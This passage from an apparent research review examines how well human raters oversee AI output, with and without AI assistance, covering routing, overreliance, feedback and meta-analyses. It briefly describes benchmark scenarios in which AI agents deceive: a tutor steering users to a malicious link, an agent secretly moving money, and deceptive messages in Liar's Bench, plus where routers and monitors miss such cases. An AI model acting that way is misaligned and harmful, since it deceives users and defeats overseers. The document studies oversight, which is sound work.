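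Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance. But their raters did no worse on the AI's errors than people without assistance, so by the definition used so far, the candidate answers didn't help there but did no measurable harm on average. They did do harm on particular questions. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions (training and test together), both candidates were wrong, and the majority of assisted raters answered wrongly where the unaided majority had been right. Some of these questions were matters of taste, such as which cartoon caption is funniest. Others were tedious, such as working through a deeply nested logical expression, and a wrong suggestion seems to have tempted raters to skip the work. The candidates helped most with long texts, because a specific suggestion gave raters something to look for. Raters also tended to favour the first candidate even when the second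 was right.

Results for the subtasks varied widely, and each task had only a handful of questions. The researchers write that both methods improved accuracy on these questions, but their tables show a small drop for subtasks. Subtasks did help with FACTS Search, where the majority vote's accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, probably because a chain of lookups splits easily into separate ones. On the long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model did nearly every subtask itself and scored the same 62.5% alone, so people may have contributed very little. On graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%.

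On the three deception tasks, the method got all 17 questions wrong, although the unaided majority had been right on nine. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the question into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The model wrote 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks and answered them all itself with high confidence. Neither set of subtasks included a question about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so the raters had no chance to say that it was.

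### Eight tasks from AI oversight

Shi and colleagues built a larger and more systematic suite, with 3,957 items from eight datasets. Three people judged each item without assistance, three judged it with candidate answers and three with subtasks, for a total of 35,613 judgments from 416 raters. As in the earlier study, the raters were lay people from Prolific's pool of experienced AI raters. The AI comparisons use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each answering five times.

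Over all items, the unaided plurality vote was right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Only the vote was right on 12.7% of items and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so an oracle router would have scored 78.0%. The results for Gemini were similar, with an opportunity of 13.2%.

People also complemented an AI better than another AI did. On the test items, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for one choosing between people and either model. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, despite being less accurate overall. This is some of the best evidence that people contribute something a second model does not, though it covers only two models.

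In SafeAgentBench, raters judge whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. Among tasks that name specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. When they disagreed about safe tasks, Sonnet was right more often, by 15 to one. On one part of Liar's Bench, a test of spotting deceptive messages, people cleared 31 honest reports from a stock-trading AI that Sonnet had flagged as deceptive.

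The 12.7% still doesn't measure the opportunity in oversight generally. Shi and colleagues looked at more than forty datasets and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%, since a nearly perfect AI leaves people little to correct. High AI scores were the most common reason for dropping a dataset. On one test of finding hidden backdoors in code, the screening model scored 95.8%. The suite therefore covers tasks where AI still struggles, and there are fewer of these with each generation of models.

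Some of the measured opportunity may also come from quirks of the datasets. CulturalBench, the largest, asks which of four answers to a question about a culture are true, and 1,141 of its 1,227 questions have exactly one true answer. On 96 questions, Sonnet marked several answers as true and was wrong, while people were right. These questions make up about a fifth of the whole opportunity, and a company might capture much of that fifth by telling the model that usually only one answer is true. In Attune, raters pick which of two chatbot replies a user preferred without seeing the earlier conversation that the user had in mind, so a disagreement with the label may not be an error.

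### More agreement with the AI, fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues revised both kinds of assistance in response to the earlier failures. Sonnet now offered up to three distinct candidate answers, each with a reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would not simply pick its top answer. Gemini, which produced the subtasks, now had to state the overall goal and explain how each subtask related to it. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could edit, and left the rest blank. Gemini split anything still unresolved into further subtasks, and the rater reviewed a combined answer at the end.

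Overall scores barely changed, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with candidates and 64.5% with subtasks. The next table separates the items each model got right on its own from those it got wrong. The "AI right" column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Plurality vote of three raters | AI right | AI wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet: no assistance | about 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
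| Compared with Sonnet: three candidates | about 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Compared with Gemini: no assistance | about 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Compared with Gemini: subtasks | about 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Sonnet got about 1,370 items wrong. People working alone corrected about 500 of these errors, and people who saw the candidates corrected about 280. The opportunity therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and the oracle's score from 78% to about 72%. The theory predicts this lower ceiling when assistance makes people's answers more like the AI's.

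Averages over the whole suite also hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the plurality vote's accuracy on the 3,163 test items.

| Task | What the rater judges | Alone | Candidates | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which answers about a culture are true | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a robot should do a task | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| Attune | Which reply the user preferred | 46% | 50% | 45% |
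| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 47% | 42% | 48% |
| FACTS | What the answer to a lookup question is | 80% | 53% | 77% |
| BBEH-Safety | Puzzles, sarcasm, captions and similar reasoning | 40% | 42% | 48% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an agent is secretly doing harm | 61% | 66% | 72% |
| Diff-Aware | When law or medicine calls for treating groups differently | 38% | 69% | 72% |

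Both methods helped greatly on Diff-Aware, where the models knew much more than the raters, but it has only 58 test items. Results collapsed on FACTS because both assistants worked without web search. Sonnet's candidates for hard lookup questions therefore came from memory, and they seem to have drawn raters away from answers that people had found when they worked alone. A company is unlikely to build a fact-checking assistant without search, so this part of the harm is weak evidence of how assistants would perform in real use.

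A lack of search cannot explain the losses on tasks that need no lookup. On Liar's Bench and Attune, Sonnet's favourite candidate was often wrong while another on the list was right. In those cases, raters who picked from the list chose the right alternative only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would have done much better.

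The wording of the candidates may have revealed which one Sonnet rated more likely. In one Liar's Bench conversation, an assistant gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. The label is "deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet privately put 95% on "not deceptive" and argued for it plainly, while its reason for the right answer began "one could argue". Two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive". Shuffling the order doesn't hide the model's preference if it writes a strong case for the answer it rates more likely and a weak one for the other. By contrast, in Jain and colleagues' opposed fact-checks, each side came from a run of the model that had reached that conclusion, and raters were not drawn towards the wrong one.

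The subtasks failed for a different reason. They were meant to give people the hard parts, but Gemini was rarely unsure. On CulturalBench it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank, so raters mostly read through its answers. Those answers can be persuasive. On one Attune item, Gemini broke the choice between two replies into smaller questions and answered "Option B" to the two that decided it: which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy, and which was better overall. It also noted that the replies shared the same middle and closing text, but that played no part in the final choice. All three raters chose B, although the user and all three unaided raters had preferred A. The breakdown looked like careful reasoning, but the two deciding answers only restated Gemini's preference.

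Splitting a question into subtasks can also lose an answer that the model already had. One FACTS item asks for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other Danes. Gemini could answer it correctly when asked directly, but in the subtask version it showed raters separate guesses about the other two people. Each of the three raters started from a different guess and ended up with a different wrong director. Large increases in the time raters spent did not reliably come with higher accuracy.

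### Why routers missed the corrections

People's falling accuracy on items the AI gets wrong would matter less if a router could find the items on which people still do better. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

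That is a demanding standard, because a company would not know in advance whether people or the AI would be better at each task. Pairing Sonnet with unaided people and following whichever side had stronger internal agreement gained 0.9 points over using Sonnet alone. This is statistically significant, but an oracle would have gained 12 points. The 0.9-point gain amounts to about 29 items, nearly all from CulturalBench and FACTS, while gains and losses on the other six tasks cancel out. Xu and colleagues' small gain was also mostly on factual questions. Routing seems to carry over weakly from fact-checking to other factual tasks, and not much further.

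A router needs confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. It was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% for Gemini's, and 64% for the level of agreement among people. Rescaling brings confidence closer to average accuracy, but doesn't make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

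The signal disappeared on deception tasks. Xu and colleagues tested 39 versions of GPT-5-mini's confidence on 306 deception items, and the best scored 52%. But accuracy rises with confidence in their chart for SHADE-Arena alone, so a weak signal may exist within that task. People had the most to offer on deception items, which made up 19% of the test questions but a third of those that only people got right. The router captured none of that potential gain.

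Shi and colleagues found the same concentration with stronger models. On SafeAgentBench, Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena, three routers all missed the same roughly 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, the share that all three missed was 3% to 4%. The AI's errors on the safety tasks tend to be consistent. In 39 cases on unsafe robot tasks where people were right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the rule kept that answer.

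One alternative is to send each question to people or to the AI depending on its kind. In small samples, Xu and colleagues found what looked like a clear division of labour. In Hidden Agenda, people caught tutors that manipulated users socially, for example to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links and code. In SHADE-Arena, people caught everyday signs of fraud and the AI caught wrong payment amounts. Among the 60 Hidden Agenda test conversations, only people were right on seven and only the AI was right on six.

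Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written rules and had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, use them to route items in their own suite. On average, the router scored about a point below the AI alone. It scored about five points higher than the AI on Liar's Bench and about seven points lower on CulturalBench. Which items people are good at apparently depends heavily on the dataset, so a company would have to learn this again for each use.

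Training a router on records of who was right did not solve the problem either. The researchers tried several methods on a small open model whose internals they could read, and none consistently beat the better source. Some relied almost entirely on one source. One sent 95.8% of questions to people, while a simpler router for Gemini never chose people and missed all 418 available corrections.

The labels for deception tasks may also be unreliable. In SHADE-Arena, an agent has an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript as deceptive if the agent completed the secret task. An agent that tried and failed would count as innocent, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found such a case. They first took a transcript as an example of raters trusting the AI assistant too much, but when they read it, they found that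 the agent had done what the assistant described.

### Harm, or only a failure to help?

The two studies found different effects when the assistant was wrong. Xu and colleagues' raters did no worse with candidate answers, and possibly slightly better. The estimated gain was 5.3 points, with a plausible range from a loss of about two to a gain of about 13. Shi and colleagues' raters did much worse. The first study scored individuals and the second scored plurality votes, but this does not fully explain the difference, because individual raters in the second study also lost 12.6 points with candidates and 10.8 with subtasks when the AI was wrong.

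The choice of items probably explains part of this. Xu and colleagues gave assistance only on questions where the AI was unsure. Unaided people were right on only 19% of the AI's errors on these questions, so assistance could not lower their accuracy much, and an unsure model is more likely to list the right answer second. Shi and colleagues gave assistance on everything, including items where the model was confidently wrong. A company that uses a router would show assistance mainly on uncertain items, so Xu and colleagues' result is more relevant to it. But restricting assistance to uncertain items doesn't guarantee that it is harmless. Jain and colleagues' raters also saw only uncertain sentences, and the explanation and verdict still lowered their accuracy on the assistant's errors by about 16 points.

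Weaker design may explain another part. Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate Prolific studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so they describe their comparisons as observational. On SafeAgentBench, only 11 people did all the unaided ratings, about 175 each, while 43 people worked with subtasks. If those 11 were unusually careful, or improved with practice, the assistance would look worse than it was. Each assistance method also used a different model, so a difference between methods could come from the models instead. The researchers also sorted items by the models' separate answers, and on FACTS and CulturalBench those models could search the web while the assistants could not. The assistant therefore did not always give wrong advice on items in the "AI wrong" column.

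The researchers also caught two mistakes that could easily have reversed their findings. Because old data was included, the unaided group had about seven ratings per FACTS question instead of three, which made it look better because larger groups vote more accurately. On CulturalBench, the software discarded 26% of the unaided answers because people typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. This error alone produced most of the subtasks' apparent advantage on that dataset.

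Despite these doubts, the fall from about 37% to 21% is too large to dismiss, and it is in the same direction as the losses in Jain's and Si's fact-checking experiments. In the earlier 2026 study, about two thirds of the gain from candidate answers came from questions that the AI had answered correctly on its own. In the later one, people gained on average only on such questions.

Neither study tested giving raters quotations without a verdict, which had worked best for new raters in the fact-checking experiment. Both showed raters the model's conclusions, as candidate answers or pre-filled subtasks. FACTS would be a good place to try quotations without a verdict. On its test items, people scored 80% alone, Sonnet with web search scored 81%, and an oracle choosing between them would have scored 91%, so an assistant that finds sources and leaves the answer to the rater could raise scores.

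## Pooled studies and tests of professionals

Most of the experiments so far tested a handful of designs on people recruited from Prolific. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, can show whether their results are typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers and contains 370 comparisons, because many of the experiments had several conditions or measures.

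Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "synergy" and measure it with Hedges' g. This is the team's average score minus the average of whichever member did better alone, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If the AI does better alone, the team scores 2.3 points below it, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is −0.23. Dividing by the standard deviation puts accuracy on photographs and errors in estimating house prices on the same scale.

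| Comparison | g | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, people better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Rating an answer as accurate or inaccurate means choosing from fixed options, and in the 2026 test suites the AI usually beat the raters. Rating AI output therefore tends to fall into both groups of tasks that showed losses. When the AI was better alone, people scored much higher with its help than without it (g = 0.74), but lower than the AI alone.

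One set of experiments in the pool shows the pattern clearly because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI (73%) on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they could not test this directly with their data. If they are right, a rater's own skill may matter more than the design of the assistant.

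The average is a poor guide to any particular design. Nearly all the variation between results (97.7%) came from real differences between experiments, not sampling error. Explanations, confidence figures and the type of participant made no significant difference, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare designs that show quotations without a verdict. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the review also offers little evidence about routers. Methods that combine separate answers have done better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that combined separately made human and AI diagnoses beat both medical professionals and AI systems alone.

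### Newer AI, similar result

Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, but an update limited to generative AI suggests that losses persist. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers, and the agents will keep adding new studies. By late October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

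The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because the other 91% of comparisons came from experiments that never measured the AI alone. The agents may also have misread papers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each step, and an AI from a different model family checked further samples.

In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Average scores also rose in fact-checking experiments where people caught fewer errors, so these gains don't show that explanations helped people catch errors. Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from Prolific may understate how much AI helps other people. But the two groups also did different tasks, and the difference is in gains over people working alone.

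### Whether people had a chance to learn

A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development argues that the 2024 result reflects the design of the experiments as much as the people in them. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) returned to the same 74 studies and recorded whether each condition gave people a chance to learn. Two researchers coded each study independently. Typically, participants came for one session, had no practice and made about 30 decisions without finding out which were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answer after each case, which the researchers call outcome feedback.

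They then estimated synergy with and without feedback, using many statistical models that differed on such points as whether feedback matters and whether journals favour positive results. They averaged the models' estimates, giving more weight to models that fit the data better.

| Conditions | Comparisons | g against the better of the two | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
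| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In conditions with explanations, the data favoured, by a factor of 21, models in which feedback matters. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the correct answers and so learn when the AI is reliable.

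The reanalysis uses the same measurements and the average is still negative, so the original finding stands. Both estimates with feedback are positive, but their ranges include zero, and the more encouraging one is based on 24 comparisons. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. The effect stayed in the same direction when the researchers accounted for the features in the original review one at a time. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, an October 2026 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, calls the 2024 verdict "overly pessimistic". That is fair in that researchers have tested little, but nobody has yet shown that feedback produces synergy.

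The clearest estimate in the reanalysis is the loss from explanations without feedback, as when a rater reads an AI's argument and never learns whether the rating was right. A company could provide feedback by mixing in items that already have golden labels and telling raters whether they rated those items correctly. It could do this only for items that experts can check, though, and oversight matters most for items they can't check.

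Feedback could also teach raters to trust the AI too much. In the three studies with data on each decision, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This improves scores, but a rater who learns from 100 correct verdicts that the AI is nearly always right may be less likely to catch its next error.

### When the assistant does the practising

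AI help can also take away the practice people learn from. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people from Prolific. In each, one group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the other worked without AI. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

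| Trial | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without any AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without any AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI. This rule excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second trial tested participants before the AI appeared. The loss shrank to six points (p = .019), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

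In the second trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had mostly used it to get answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have already differed in ways that explain the gap, but this is less likely because they had scored about equally on the earlier test.

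Both groups in the fraction trials saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. But people who copied an AI that already had the solutions made few mistakes, so they saw few corrections. The Max Planck argument therefore needs the condition that feedback can teach people only if they first try to answer.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and only once, so the effect may fade within hours or grow with daily use. Participants were not paid more for correct answers. People can also practise fractions within minutes, whereas fact-checking depends partly on knowing where to look. Google DeepMind's raters improved over several waves of work, even though some had used the assistant. The trials are still a reason to measure raters' unaided accuracy from time to time, and to be more wary of assistants that give answers than of those that give hints.

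### Answering before seeing the AI

One way to keep raters from automatically accepting an AI's answer is to make them commit to their own first. Researchers call a step that interrupts automatic acceptance a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose, and notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating.

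*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises mixed earlier evidence on reducing overreliance. In experiments with single decisions, withholding the AI's recommendation or asking people for their own judgment first reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. But three such measures failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

A trial in *npj Digital Medicine* tested the remedy on 48 people with medical training. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked them to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors and 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate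 in testing. Its accuracy in the trial was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% on the next three sets of ten. In the last set, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Participants did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the later blocks they did better than the failing AI, but worse than the second group's initial unaided answers.

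Schlicker and colleagues predicted that answering first would help. In the last block, the people who answered first scored 52.1% and those who saw the AI first scored 64.6%. With 24 people in each group, a simple test on the two averages gives a p-value of about .09, so the trial doesn't show that answering first does harm, but it gives no sign that answering first helps.

Participants' unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so their listening had not worsened, but they changed correct answers after seeing a wrong verdict from the AI. Their confidence in their own judgment dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18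 said they had noticed.

The heart-sound task has the same form as rating with an assistant that gives a verdict but no evidence. It also resembles a case where a company's fact-checker gets worse after an update and raters aren't told. But real assistants rarely fall to 0% accuracy, and the participants had no patient to examine and no source to look up. A rater who can search the web is better able to settle a disagreement with the assistant.

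Answering first may still be worthwhile if someone other than the rater uses the first answers. Suppose people alone are right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. With two possible answers, they would disagree with the AI on 30% of cases if it is 90% accurate, 50% if it is 50% accurate, and 75% if it is always wrong. One doctor with ten recordings would struggle to notice this rise in disagreement, but a hospital that compared the 240 first answers that 24 doctors gave in each block would see it at once. Schlicker and colleagues likewise want hospitals and developers to monitor such systems, so that detection does not depend on the doctor treating the patient.

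Committing first can also cause the opposite error: Campagner and colleagues' clinicians, who gave their own diagnosis first, often ignored the AI's good advice.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people defer as much to a human colleague as to an AI, using 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI. The mark was either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (it deserved 2). Teachers also saw which of the student's five answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark before giving their own.

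When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

The 0.30-point difference between the groups, on a ten-point scale, is small compared with the error that remained in both. The original mark was three points off, and teachers corrected only about half of that, even with the correct answers marked in front of them. Most of the remaining error would have occurred with a human colleague too. No group graded without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of this error came from the suggestion.

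The reason for the difference is also unclear. The paper attributes most of it to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, but it also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both scenarios. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* highlights that younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most to a harsh AI. The paper presents this finding more cautiously, since some of the differences between these groups could be due to chance.

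The right answer was easy to see, so the experiment measures deference separately from the ability to detect errors. It is therefore more informative about people who review an AI rater's verdicts than about people who have to find hidden errors. If the pattern carries over, a reviewer may be slower to overturn an AI that wrongly rejects a good answer than one that wrongly passes a bad answer. Passing a bad answer is usually the worse mistake in safety work, but teachers also left much of that error uncorrected, whatever the label. Megalokonomou told Monash that it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". Jain and colleagues' raters were warned of this twice, and many still followed wrong verdicts.

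### Checking finished work

Researchers who check other researchers' papers are closer to raters, because they judge finished work and look for flaws. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues compared teams that assessed whether the results of quantitative social-science papers could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance had no measurable advantage over teams without it, and they detected fewer major errors. People produced the work under review, so the study did not test whether an AI's errors are harder to find with that AI's help.

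In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people aged 19 to 35 with at least basic Python skills each completed six small programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed an automatic check on two others, with a comment explaining the fault, and passed the check despite a silent defect on the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

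Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the defects they fixed as on those they missed (10.8 minutes against 5.8). Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only seven people were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

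Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the other attempts broke down. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all 71 cases:

| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
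| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect this way | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect without a targeted test. The largest loss, 25 cases, came between general checking and testing something specific. A critique that points to a suspicious line, like those CriticGPT gave to OpenAI's contractors, could help there. Participants usually understood the defect once they had evidence that exposed it, which supports showing raters evidence.

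After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, mostly because people wrote more specific tests and read the test results better. Average confidence hardly changed. The improvement fits the Max Planck argument about feedback, but everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain, and one participant began to suspect a trap in the questions.

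A visible failure also made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task that had failed its check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, it is a problem for anyone who rates a good AI's output, because most errors will come after a long run of correct answers.
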